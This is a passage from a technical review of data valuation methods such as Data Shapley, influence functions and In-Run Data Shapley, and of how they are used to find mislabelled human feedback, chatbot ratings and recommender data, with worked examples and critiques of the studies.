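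One of their tests was to find watermarks, which are unusual images that a developer adds to the training data to be able to prove ownership of the model later. Watermarks made up 10% of the 10,000 images. Averaging each image's value over the reference set didn't separate them well, because both watermarks and normal images had low values for some reference examples. It worked better to rank each image by its highest value for any single reference example instead. A normal image should help with at least one reference example, but a watermark resembles none of them. The same approach might find garbled conversations in human feedback, though it could also flag rare but legitimate requests.

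### Scoring groups of examples

A developer can also reduce the computation by valuing groups of examples instead of individual examples. Ghorbani and Zou divided 60,000 hospital records into 146 groups by sex, race and age, and used truncated Monte Carlo to value each group. Going through one complete order then takes 146 training runs instead of 60,000.

Loizou and Tsoumakos split the dataset into equal chunks of, for example, 250 rows and give each chunk a single score. Their method trains on about 50 random subsets, replacing any that produce a model with accuracy below 50%, and uses a gradient step to estimate the effect of adding each chunk. The scores aren't strictly Shapley values, because the method selects and weights subsets differently from the Shapley formula.

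The method was 81 to 200 times as fast as G-Shapley and 1,366 to 2,300 times as fast as truncated Monte Carlo on three tables of about 40,000 to 60,000 rows, using chunks of 250 rows. The advantage was smaller with smaller or larger chunks.

Loizou and Tsoumakos removed the lowest-valued data and measured the accuracy of a model trained on the rest. They didn't measure how many wrong labels the method found. On census data with 20% of the labels flipped, truncated Monte Carlo was almost 12% more accurate after they removed a tenth of the data, but the chunk method was ahead after they removed more.

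If the flips were spread at random, that later lead can't come mainly from removing wrong labels. A chunk of 256 rows would contain about 51 wrong labels, with a standard deviation of six. Even if the chunks were ranked perfectly, those in the worst tenth would contain about 62 wrong labels each. Removing them would reduce the share of wrong labels in the dataset from 20% to 19.5%, while discarding three correct labels for every wrong one.

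Chunks make more sense when errors occur together. Loizou and Tsoumakos also tried predicting air quality and household electricity use from sensor records with missing measurements. One-day chunks worked better than one-month chunks, because removing a month also removed many good days. With human feedback, a developer could group the labels by rater or by the day the raters worked. A low value would suggest which group to check, but someone would still have to check its labels individually.

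### Updating the values when data arrive

Adding examples to a feedback dataset can change the values of those already in it. Yang and colleagues propose D-Shap, which avoids recomputing the values from scratch each time. It keeps a table with a row for each training example and a column for each reference example. Each cell holds the training example's value for that reference example.

When a new reference example arrives, D-Shap estimates its column by averaging the columns of similar reference examples. When a new training example arrives, D-Shap recalculates only the columns for reference examples that the new example is likely to affect. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, those are the reference examples that now have the new example as a close neighbour. For an image network, D-Shap uses the 20 training images with the most similar internal representations.

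The table shows the time needed to add one training example, and the rank correlation of the resulting values with those from a long Monte Carlo run:

| Model | Truncated Monte Carlo: time | Correlation | D-Shap: time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.3 hours | 0.88 | 59 seconds | 0.88 |
| Decision tree | 15 minutes | 0.79 | 75 seconds | 0.76 |
| Support-vector machine | 1.9 hours | 0.81 | 93 seconds | 0.64 |
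| Image network | 36 hours | 0.43 | 6.5 minutes | 0.46 |
| Citation network | 200 hours | 0.82 | 4.2 minutes | 0.71 |

D-Shap was much faster in every case. It was less accurate for three of the five models, though only slightly for the decision tree. Neither method ranked the values well for the image network. The speed comparison doesn't include building the first table, which took up to an hour and a half. Adding a reference example took less than five milliseconds, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.91.

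Yang and colleagues also tested two methods that train a second model to predict Shapley values. One of them, *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), predicted the values in a second or less. But its rank correlations were only 0.03 to 0.52, and training the predictor took more than ten hours for each of the two neural networks.

D-Shap can build its first table without a reference set by using each training example in turn as the reference. This is risky for finding label errors, because if 20% of the training labels are wrong, 20% of the columns will score examples higher for agreeing with a wrong label. When raters share a bias, examples with biased labels will raise each other's scores. Trusted reference examples are safer for cleaning data. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether D-Shap finds mislabelled examples.

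### Finding the votes that decide a prediction

The nearest-neighbour formula above uses the soft performance measure, the share of correct votes, so it gives credit for every correct vote, including those that don't change the outcome. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for $k$-Nearest Neighbors Classification* uses the hard measure described earlier and counts how often an example decides the majority.

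For each training example, the algorithm counts the subsets in which adding that example changes the prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Only the k nearest examples in a subset can vote, so the algorithm can build up these counts by working through the sorted list from both ends, without listing every subset. The number of steps is proportional to nk², where n is the number of training examples.

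With two possible labels, an example with the correct label can never make a right prediction wrong, and an example with the wrong label can never fix a wrong prediction. The assumption behind NASH, Tian and colleagues' selection method, therefore holds exactly for this classifier.

In the case with four training examples, the mismatched one has a hard Banzhaf value of −0.875, and the other three each have a value of 0.125. The mismatched example's value is so low because the algorithm counts a tie as a wrong prediction, and with K = 2 a single mismatch is enough to cause a tie.

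The algorithm processed a million training examples within a ten-hour limit, while computing exact Shapley values for the same hard measure was infeasible with 10,000. Both tests used only one reference example, so a full reference set would take many times as long without parallel computing. The soft Shapley formula was even faster.

As the F1 scores given earlier showed, it was also much better at finding planted errors. The table gives the average recall in the same test:

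| Method | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Soft Shapley | 50% |
| Influence functions | 45% |
| Beta Shapley | 38% |
| Hard Shapley | 29% |
| Hard Banzhaf | 23% |
| Leave-one-out | 15% |
| Random | 8% |

Precision was about half of recall for every method, so the methods flagged about twice as many labels as the researchers had flipped. Even with soft Shapley values, only about a quarter of the flagged labels were wrong. The results for individual datasets are also less certain than they look, because the researchers seem to have scored only about 22 flipped labels per dataset (the recall figures are all multiples of about 1/22).

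As described earlier, though, correcting the labels with the lowest hard values improved accuracy more than correcting those with the lowest soft values. A developer who wants to measure the error rate or find careless raters should therefore use the soft values, while one who wants a better model and can recheck only a few labels has reason to try the hard values.

The hard measure works only for labels that are either right or wrong. The researchers leave out numerical labels because a numerical prediction has no majority for a single example to overturn. To use the measure on star ratings, a developer would first have to turn them into categories, such as satisfied and dissatisfied, which would lose the difference between a rating that is one star off and one that is four stars off.

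## Cleaning ratings and engagement labels from chatbot conversations

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, appear to have been the first to apply Data Shapley to people's ratings of a chatbot. They wanted a model that could tell which of two conversations had gone better, and most of their labels were star ratings from users. Their system, CMADE (Comparison Model for Automatic Dialog Evaluation), learns from these ratings and uses a version of the nearest-neighbour formula to remove doubtful ratings.

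### Star ratings from Alexa users

The ratings came from the 2018 Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon customers talked to chatbots through their Alexa devices. Liang and colleagues used 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films with the winning chatbot, Gunrock. At the end of a conversation, the chatbot asked the user to rate, from one to five, how likely they were to talk to it again.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
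|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 10.7% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 44.0% |

An expert read 50 random conversations that users had rated five stars and gave 27 of them four stars or fewer. The users may still have been right, since they presumably knew best whether they wanted to come back. A later section discusses whose judgement should count.

Two researchers also read about 400 random pairs of conversations and judged after which one they would be more likely to return. Their agreement was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liang and colleagues dropped the pairs that the researchers couldn't decide, then counted how often the users' ratings favoured the other conversation:

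| Gap between the two users' ratings | Pairs where the experts disagreed with the ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 45% |
| 2 stars | 38% |
| 3 stars | 22% |
| 4 stars | 16% |

A one-star gap barely predicts which conversation the experts preferred, and one-star gaps are the most common kind. Given the shares of each rating above, they make up nearly 40% of random pairs with unequal ratings. If a developer turned these ratings into preference comparisons, the experts would reverse about 35% of the labels.

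### Three stages of training

CMADE is in effect a small reward model for whole conversations, built on the language model BERT. It scores each conversation and turns the difference between two scores into a probability, using the same formula as a reward model. Liang and colleagues trained it in three stages.

The first stage doesn't use ratings. They made two damaged copies of each conversation, replacing a random user turn in one and a random chatbot turn in the other with a turn from a different conversation. They then trained BERT to score the real conversation above the damaged copies, so that it would learn features related to how smoothly a conversation flows.

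In the second stage, they replaced each rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar conversations, as measured by those features. A five-star conversation whose neighbours average 3.2 stars counts as 3.2. They then trained the model on random pairs of conversations, treating the one with the higher smoothed rating as better. Smoothing reduces the effect of a wrong rating on its own conversation, but also lets it affect the ratings of similar conversations.

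In the third stage, Liang and colleagues returned to the original ratings. They computed a Shapley value for each rated conversation, removed the conversations with negative values, and trained the model further on pairs of the remaining ones. They used 200 of the expert-judged pairs as the reference set and kept the other 203 for testing.

### Shapley values from pairs of conversations

The nearest-neighbour formula in the previous section needs labels that either match or don't. Here, each training label is a number of stars, and each reference label says only which of two conversations is better. Liang and colleagues therefore predict a rating for each conversation in a reference pair by averaging the ratings of its K nearest training conversations. If the experts preferred conversation p to conversation q, the utility of a training subset S is

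v(S) = (predicted rating of p) − (predicted rating of q)

By additivity, the Shapley value of a training conversation is its value for predicting p's rating minus its value for predicting q's. To calculate the values for p, sort the N training conversations from nearest (1) to farthest (N), and let y_i be the rating of conversation i. Then

s_N = y_N / N

s_i = s_(i+1) + (y_i − y_(i+1)) / K × min(K, i) / i

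This is the earlier recursion with star ratings in place of matches. The developer repeats it for q, subtracts one result from the other, and averages the differences over all the reference pairs. For the Alexa data, the whole calculation took less than five seconds.

Suppose three training conversations, a, b and c, have ratings of 5, 1 and 4, and K is 1. From nearest to farthest, the order is a, b, c for p and c, b, a for q. For p, the calculation starts with c, whose value is 4/3 = 1.33. The value of b is 1.33 + (1 − 4) × 1/2 = −0.17, and the value of a is −0.17 + (5 − 1) × 1 = 3.83.

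| Training conversation | Rating | Value for p | Value for q | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3.83 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| b | 1 | −0.17 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| c | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | −1.33 |

The Shapley values add up to 1, the predicted rating for p (5) minus that for q (4). CMADE would remove c because its high rating raises the predicted rating of the conversation the experts liked less.

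But c's rating may be right. The experts said only that p was better than q, and both could have been good conversations. The predictions of 5 and 4 already rank them correctly. The utility increases whenever the gap widens, so a high rating near the losing conversation lowers the Shapley value of its training example even when it doesn't harm the ranking. Liang and colleagues used the difference in ratings instead of accuracy because it allows an exact formula.

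The recursion gives a training conversation among the K nearest to p a value for p of approximately (y − 3.7)/K, where y is its rating and 3.7 is the average rating in the data. These values determine whether CMADE keeps the rating. Fours and fives therefore gain value near conversations that the experts preferred and lose value near those they rejected, while ratings of three or less do the opposite.

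Liang and colleagues set K to 50, so a training conversation is, on average, among the nearest neighbours of only about six of the 400 conversations in the reference pairs. Whether a five-star rating is kept depends mostly on whether the experts preferred more of those six than they rejected. Six is a small sample, and experts can reject a good conversation because the other one in the pair was better.

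### How much the cleaning helped

Liang and colleagues tested versions of the system with different stages left out. Accuracy is the share of the 203 test pairs on which the model agreed with the experts.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict the star rating directly | 64.0% |
| Pairs from the original ratings, no cleaning | 73.0% |
| The same, with the 200 expert pairs added as training data | 74.9% |
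| Stage 3 only (Shapley cleaning) | 71.4% |
| Stage 2 only (smoothing) | 75.5% |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 76.4% |
| Stages 1 and 3 | 78.8% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 83.7% |
| All three stages | 89.2% |

Some of the largest gains came from steps that don't use Shapley values. Training on pairs instead of predicting star ratings added nine percentage points, and the first two stages added almost 11 more. Even without cleaning, the model agreed with the experts more often than the users' ratings did, presumably because some of the users' errors cancelled out.

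Shapley cleaning made little difference unless the features were good. Used alone, it gave slightly lower accuracy than no cleaning. It added less than one point after smoothing without the first stage, and 5.5 points after both earlier stages. The nearest-neighbour formula needs features that reflect quality and not just topic, and BERT's original features may not have captured what made a conversation go well. All the conversations were about films, so the method might work less well on a dataset with many topics.

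The 5.5-point gain amounts to about 11 of the 203 test pairs. If Liang and colleagues had tested the two versions on separate samples of that size, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. They tested both on the same pairs, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but they don't report how many pairs went from right to wrong. The standard errors they give for their agreement scores match a test set of about 406 pairs, so the true ones should be about 1.4 times as large.

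It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing conversations. The third stage includes another round of training on the original ratings, which might have helped even if Liang and colleagues had kept every conversation. They could have checked this by repeating the stage with no conversations removed, or with the same number removed at random.

A related experiment suggests that the values were informative. Liang and colleagues removed training conversations one at a time, starting with the lowest-valued, and tested nearest-neighbour models on the expert pairs. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, whereas removing conversations at random lowered it. They report a similar trend after retraining a model on the remaining data.

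The paper also argues that the 200 expert pairs were more useful for cleaning than for training, since adding them to the training data raised accuracy only from 73.0% to 74.9%. But that test skipped the first two stages. A fairer test would have added the pairs after those stages, when accuracy was already 83.7%, and compared the result with 89.2%.

The same two experts supplied the reference labels and the test labels. The 89.2% therefore measures how well CMADE predicts their judgements, and some of the gain may come from learning preferences the experts share. The figure doesn't show that CMADE is better at predicting whether users will come back.

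Liang and colleagues give one example of a five-star conversation with a negative value. The chatbot fails to recognise the Harry Potter films, changes the subject to superheroes, then asks the user to repeat the answer "super man". The user replies, "stop i gotta go". Five stars looks like a mistake here, although the user may have enjoyed the attempt. Liang and colleagues don't report how many conversations the system removed or how many of those conversations' ratings were wrong.

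### Engagement labels written by rules

Liang, Liang and Yu (2021) used Shapley values on unrated conversations in *HERALD*, which aims to detect the turns at which a user loses interest in talking to a chatbot. Instead of paying people to label thousands of turns, they wrote rules to label them automatically and then tried to correct the rules' mistakes. The errors in HERALD's training labels therefore come from these rules rather than from human annotators, although people did label the reference turns.

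The rules use text patterns and an existing classifier that identifies what a speaker is doing, such as complaining or hesitating. They label a turn as disengaged if the user complains about the chatbot, shows dislike of the topic, asks to stop or change the subject, or ends with a reply such as "I don't know" or "Yeah". Turns ending with such replies made up 20% of turns in spoken conversations with Gunrock, compared with 5% in ConvAI2, a collection of typed conversations with several chatbots. The researchers suggest that people give more of these short answers when speaking because they have less time to think.

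Rules like these make predictable mistakes. In one conversation, the speech recogniser seems to have dropped the word "don't" from a user's request to stop talking about films, so the rules labelled the turn as engaged. In another, a user disagreed with the chatbot and called a film fantastic, but the rules labelled the turn as disengaged because it contained the word "disagree".

### How HERALD flips a label

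HERALD corrects the labels in five steps:

1. Train BERT on the rules' labels, and use it to turn each turn into a list of features.
2. Make two copies of every training turn, one labelled "engaged" and the other "disengaged".
3. Calculate the nearest-neighbour Shapley value of every copy, with expert-labelled turns as the reference set and K = 10.
4. Remove all the copies with negative values.
5. Train BERT further on the copies that remain.

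If the rules labelled a turn "engaged" and only the "disengaged" copy survives, the procedure has flipped the label. HERALD corrected the labels in the two examples above, but it missed a turn in which the chatbot asked whether the user liked films and the user asked a question of their own instead of answering.

This procedure uses the rules' labels less than the description suggests. Every turn enters the Shapley calculation with both labels, so the values don't depend directly on which one the rules chose. The rules' labels matter mainly through the features that BERT learned from them. In effect, HERALD relabels each training turn by a weighted vote of the expert-labelled turns for which it is a close neighbour. A simple nearest-neighbour vote might work almost as well, but the researchers didn't test that.

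Removing only the copies with negative values also leaves some ambiguous turns in the training set. Among the ten copies nearest to a reference turn, five normally have the right label and five the wrong one. The values of all copies therefore add up to 0.5, even though a dataset containing every turn with both labels carries no information about engagement. Because the average copy has a slightly positive value, both copies of an ambiguous turn can remain, and training on them pulls the prediction towards 50%.

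*On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) describes this kind of upward shift as a severe problem for nearest-neighbour Shapley values in general. Even so, removing examples with negative values made a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate on mislabelled data. CMADE largely avoids the shift because it subtracts one conversation's values from the other's. If users had rated at random, CMADE's values would average about zero.

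### Shapley values, influence functions and TracIn

The Gunrock training set had 5,644 turns and the ConvAI2 training set had 18,306. Two experts labelled 2,831 more turns from Gunrock and 1,893 from ConvAI2 for the reference and test sets. The researchers estimated that each reference set takes less than an hour to label.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on engaged turns and accuracy on disengaged turns. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a model that labelled every ConvAI2 turn engaged would be right 89% of the time.

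| Method | Gunrock | ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| BERT trained only on the expert-labelled reference turns | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| BERT trained on the rules' labels | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| The same, then trained on the reference turns | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| HERALD, with Shapley cleaning | 86.2% | 86.2% |

This is better evidence than CMADE's for using expert labels to clean data, because the fourth method had the same automatically labelled data and expert labels as HERALD, and HERALD was still more than five percentage points better on both datasets. As with CMADE, though, the same experts labelled the reference and test turns.

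The researchers also tried cleaning the Gunrock labels with influence functions and with TracIn, which estimates an example's effect by following gradients through training.

| Way of using the expert-labelled turns | Balanced accuracy on Gunrock |
|---|---|
| As extra training data | 80.73% |
| Cleaning with influence functions | 82.96% |
| Cleaning with TracIn | 83.15% |
| Cleaning with Shapley values | 86.17% |

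Shapley values had the best result, but their three-point lead over TracIn is uncertain. The test set had only about 260 disengaged turns, so each figure has a standard error of just over one point, or more if turns from the same conversation tend to share errors. The comparison also used only one dataset.

HERALD's lead may also have little to do with averaging over subsets. Its Shapley values come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, while influence functions and TracIn use the neural network's gradients, and that difference could explain the lead instead. Testing a nearest-neighbour score without Shapley values would help to separate the two explanations. Influence functions came close to soft Shapley values in the error-detection tests described earlier, so the size of the gap also varies between tasks.

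### Clicks and purchases

Later researchers have applied Shapley values to recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on what people chose before. The data these systems use are a form of human feedback, but they mostly record what people clicked or bought rather than how much they liked it.

He and Ma (2024), in *Interpretable Triplet Importance for Personalized Ranking*, use data similar in form to preference comparisons. Each training example has a user, an item the user chose and a random item the user didn't choose. The loss is the same as for a reward model. They estimate each example's Shapley value by taking one gradient step at a time, much as in G-Shapley, and use the values to weight the loss. They also train a second model to predict the values of new examples, so that they can add more useful ones.

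They report better recommendations than existing methods on six public datasets. But their comparisons are noisy for a different reason from those in chatbot feedback. A user who didn't choose a film may never have heard of it, whereas a rater has normally seen both of the chatbot's replies.

The clearest use of Data Shapley for cleaning engagement data is at Bol, a large European online shop. Its staff had found adult products recommended on pages for children's toys because some customers had looked at both in one visit. In *Scalable Data Debugging for Neighborhood-based Recommendation with Data Shapley Values*, Kersbergen, Sprangers and colleagues (2025) valued whole browsing sessions by how much they helped a nearest-neighbour recommender predict customers' next clicks.

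The exact nearest-neighbour formula doesn't work here because a recommender's performance depends on the order of its suggestions, and neighbours don't contribute to that order independently. Kersbergen and colleagues sampled random orders of the sessions instead. They saved time by recalculating the recommendations only when a new session was similar enough to become one of the nearest neighbours. In one test, this was 1,383 to 4,105 times as fast as ordinary truncated Monte Carlo. Valuing the sessions in their largest dataset, with about two million clicks, took less than ten hours on a laptop.

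On five datasets, removing sessions with negative values improved recommendations on separate test data. Removing sessions by leave-one-out value helped less consistently, and random removal made little difference. Removing the longest sessions, which might come from automated programs, helped slightly at first and then made recommendations worse.

The lowest-valued data included a session with 83 clicks on toys for children of very different ages and the purchases of a customer who had bought more than 100 PlayStation controllers, probably to resell them. These records were probably accurate but a poor guide to what other customers wanted. In one low-valued session, a customer had looked at a folding laundry basket that a seller had wrongly listed as a baby bath.

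Kersbergen and colleagues also changed the performance measure so that 20% of it depended on the share of recommended products that were sustainable. Removing the lowest-valued 5% of the data then improved both that share and the accuracy of the recommendations. They warn that their faster method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. The group presented the same approach again in 2026, in *Illoominate*.

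Kersbergen and colleagues knew of only one other use of Data Shapley in recommender systems. There were at least two more, in a paper by He and Ma and in *Beyond Models! Explainable Data Valuation and Metric Adaption for Recommendation* (2025).

### Ratings in recommender data

*Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to prune the data that recommender systems are trained on. Three of its four datasets came from Amazon reviews with star ratings, but the method ignores the number of stars and treats every rated product as one the customer chose.

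In a first test, Zhang and colleagues removed all ratings below three, which researchers often treat as noise. The share of relevant products in the top ten results fell by 5.3% for CDs and 6.3% for video games, compared with training on all the data. One possible reason is that someone who buys a strategy game and dislikes it may still be interested in strategy games. The test may also favour keeping low ratings if it counts products that people bought and disliked as good recommendations.

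Zhang and colleagues then valued each customer's choices with a simplified method. They trained one neural network, hid some of a customer's choices from its input, and measured how well it could still reconstruct all of them. This method requires no retraining and no trusted reference set, but it measures how useful a choice is as an input to a trained model, not how training on that choice affects the model.

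To test the method, they added random false choices equal to 20% of each customer's real ones, then removed the lowest-valued 20% of all choices. They compared this with removing the choices that the network itself considered least likely:

| Dataset | False choices found by Shapley value | False choices found by the network's prediction | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 41% | 53% | 24% |
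| CDs | 47% | 65% | 26% |
| Video games | 48% | 60% | 26% |
| Films | 45% | 62% | 24% |

The Shapley method found fewer false choices than the prediction method on every dataset, but produced better recommendations after retraining. Recommendation scores were 3.7% higher on average than without any removal, while the prediction method made little difference. As with the nearest-neighbour classifiers described earlier, the method that found the most errors didn't improve the model the most.

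The method was much worse at finding false choices of popular products. It found 21 to 37% of them, compared with about 25% for random removal, and the top-ten results for CDs and video games got slightly worse. Without a trusted reference set, a false choice looks plausible if many other people made the same one, as with the shared rater biases discussed earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also show the values for one customer's music purchases. An album the customer had rated five stars had the lowest value, below all three false choices the researchers had added. The low value suggests that the album helped little in predicting the customer's other purchases, but it gives no reason to doubt the rating.

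### Labels from crowd workers

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* includes a comparison with random removal, which CMADE's main test lacked. Its method doesn't use Shapley values or trusted reference labels. The researchers trained an image classifier on crowd workers' labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, removed the labels the method flagged, and retrained. They did this with three sets of labels: the majority vote of three workers, the label from one worker, and a set that uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one.

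| Labels | Share removed | Removed labels that were wrong | Accuracy with all data | After removing flagged labels | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.2% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| One worker | 12.3% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Wrong label if available | 29.8% | 97.5% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |

Almost all the improvement came from choosing the right examples to remove, since removing the same number at random raised accuracy by less than one point. On the original CIFAR-10 labels, which had few errors, the method removed 0.2% of the examples and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

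Star ratings are harder to clean than image labels. Most people would agree on whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, so a wrong label conflicts with the labels of many similar photographs. But two users can have nearly identical conversations with a chatbot and rate them two stars and five stars without either making a mistake.

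## Gradient-based scores for individual preference comparisons

Repeated retraining is impractical for reward models and language models. With 15,000 preference comparisons and an hour per training run, a single random order would take about 20 months. Gradient-based valuation takes less computation and needs no nearest-neighbour stand-in, because gradients show how each example changes the model that the developer is training.

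### Values from a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes In-Run Data Shapley, which treats each training step as a cooperative game. The players are the examples the model learns from in that step (the batch), and the payoff is the fall in the loss on the reference set.

The gradient of a loss has one number for each of the model's parameters, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Write g_i for the gradient of the loss on example i, and η for the step size. If the model learned only from a subset S of the batch, its parameters would go from w to w − η Σ g_i, with the sum running over S. The utility of S is the resulting fall in the reference loss L:

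v(S) = L(w) − L(w − η Σ g_i)

Training steps are small, so a straight-line approximation is usually close. It multiplies the movement of the parameters by the gradient of the reference loss, g_ref:

v(S) ≈ η Σ g_ref · g_i

The dot product g_ref · g_i multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Each example has its own term in the sum, so adding example i increases the utility by the same amount whatever else is in the subset. That amount is its Shapley value for the step:

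φ_i = η g_ref · g_i

By additivity, the example's value for the whole run is the sum over all the steps in which it was in the batch.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.1 and g_ref is (2, 1). An example with gradient (1, 1) has a value of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. An example with gradient (−1, 1) has a value of 0.1 × (−2 + 1) = −0.1, so learning from it makes the model slightly worse on the reference set.

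This first-order formula has no terms for interactions between the examples in a batch, so Data Shapley, leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf all give exactly the same values for the step. Other examples affect an example's value only through their earlier effects on the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues note that the formula matches an idealised version of TracIn, one of the methods in the HERALD comparison.

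Unlike an ordinary Data Shapley value, an in-run value does not measure what the model would have become without the example, because every step starts from a model that has already learned from the rest of the data. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a developer usually wants to debug one particular model, whereas retraining gives an average over many models that the same algorithm could have produced.

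### Overlapping examples

A more accurate approximation includes the curvature of the reference loss, which accounts for overlap between the effects of training examples. Suppose a model has one parameter, w = 1, and the reference loss is w²/2. Two identical training examples each have a gradient of 1, and the step size is 0.5. Training on one of them moves w to 0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125. Training on both moves w to 0 and lowers the loss by 0.5. The first-order formula gives each example a value of 0.5, for a total of 1, which is twice the actual decrease.

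The second-order formula subtracts a term for the overlap:

φ_i = η g_ref · g_i − (η²/2) g_i · H_ref Σ g_j

The sum runs over the whole batch, including example i. H_ref is the Hessian of the reference loss, a table of second derivatives that describes its curvature. Here H_ref is 1, so each example's value is 0.5 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.25. The two values add up to 0.5, the actual fall in the reference loss.

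The correction applies only to examples in the same batch. In a dataset of 15,000 comparisons with batches of 32, two copies of one comparison would share a batch about 0.2% of the time. The correction should therefore matter most when a dataset has many near-copies. Copies in different batches can still affect each other, because a comparison's gradient is usually smaller after the model has trained on a copy of it.

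### Cost and results

Calculating the dot products directly would be slow and use too much memory. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) explains that the memory needed grows with the batch size times the number of parameters. For a batch of 32 and a model with eight billion parameters, the gradients would contain 256 billion numbers.

Wang and colleagues avoid storing them with a technique they call the ghost dot product. Within one layer of a network, an example's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists: the layer's inputs, a, and the error signals that training passes back to its outputs, δ. The dot product of two examples' gradients is then

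g_1 · g_2 = (a_1 · a_2) × (δ_1 · δ_2)

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each gradient has about 16.8 million entries, but the right-hand side needs only 8,193 multiplications. With text, the calculation covers every pair of token positions, so long conversations require more computation. The developer adds reference examples to the training batch, and one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) provides all the values the calculation needs.

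Training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took about as long with first-order values as without them, and roughly twice as long with second-order values. Both methods were more than 30 times as fast as the direct calculation. The first-order approximation of the change in loss had a rank correlation above 0.94 with the true change.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about ten billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, using the Pile's own validation set as the reference. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. When they removed these texts and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. First-order values worked about as well, and influence functions worked slightly less well. Some of the removed texts were junk, but others may just have been unlike the reference set.

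They also tested whether the values could trace a text to its source. They took a Wikipedia passage about a musician from the training data and used a new story on a similar topic as the reference. Among about 320,000 training texts, the original passage ranked 146th on average by first-order value, 142nd by second-order value and 292nd by influence function. The overlap term made almost no difference in this test.

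These results are for pretraining text, which has no human labels. Two limits also matter for feedback data. First, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer needs the reference set before training starts. Developers who save copies of the model during training can still compute approximate values later. Second, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. Wang and colleagues used the plain formula as a stand-in for Adam, and the 2026 follow-up extends the method to Adam.

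### What flipping a label does to its value

For preference comparisons, the first-order formula shows exactly how a wrong label changes an example's value. Let d be the model's score for response A minus its score for response B, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) be the probability that the model gives to A. Write ∇d for the gradient of d. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the comparison's gradient is

−(1 − p) ∇d if the label is A

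p ∇d if the label is B

The two gradients point in opposite directions, and the one for B is p/(1 − p) = exp(d) times as long. The value is the gradient's dot product with a fixed g_ref, so flipping the label from A to B multiplies it by −exp(d). If d = 1, a value of 1 becomes −2.72.

The table gives the values for a comparison where the reference set favours A. One unit is the fall in reference loss that the step would produce if the gradient had a weight of 1 instead of 1 − p or p.

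| Model's margin for A (d) | Value if the label is A | Value if the label is B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| −3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

In every row, one label has a positive value and the other a negative one. When a label's value is negative, the developer can therefore conclude that the reference set supports the other label. A negative value for a star rating doesn't show which rating the reference set supports.

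The two values always differ by 1, so correcting a wrong label gains the same amount whatever the margin. Removing the comparison achieves part of that gain, and the share depends on the margin. It is 95% when the model already favours the right response by 3 points, and half when the two responses have equal scores.

The bottom row shows how memorisation can hide an error. If the model has learned to favour B by 3 points because of a wrong label, the error has a value of only −0.05. A score calculated only at the end of training could miss it. In-run values also include earlier steps, when the error may have been easier to detect because the model still favoured A.

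These figures hold for one step with the model's parameters fixed. Flipping a label would also change the model in later steps, so it wouldn't just multiply the value for the whole run by a constant. The same algebra applies to DPO, with its log-probability margin in place of d.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, introduced earlier as a cheaper alternative to retraining, usually need only the finished model. For the reference loss, the formula is

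influence of i = −g_ref · H⁻¹ g_i

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the parameters should balance. Giving example i a small extra weight ε upsets the balance, and the parameters shift by −ε H⁻¹ g_i to restore it. The dot product with g_ref then gives the change in reference loss per unit of weight. A positive influence means that the example does harm, the opposite of the sign convention for Shapley values.

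The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Where more examples constrain the parameters, the training loss curves more steeply, so the same gradient moves them less.

An influence function approximates a leave-one-out value rather than a Shapley value, because removing an example from a training set of n is the same as changing its weight by −1/n. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is at best roughly true of a neural network.

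| Score | Models it uses | How other examples affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | Many, each trained on a subset | By being present or absent in each subset |
| In-Run, first-order | One, at every training step | Only through the current parameters |
| In-Run, second-order | One, at every training step | Also through overlap within a batch |
| Influence function | One, after training | Through the parameters and the Hessian |

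The Hessian of a large reward model is far too big to calculate. Min and colleagues use DataInf, which replaces the Hessian's inverse with an average of much simpler inverses, each built from one example's gradient. The calculation then needs only dot products between gradients. They also shorten each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 by shuffling the entries, giving each a random sign and adding them up in groups, which approximately preserves the dot products. For 100,000 comparisons, this reduces storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24 gigabytes.

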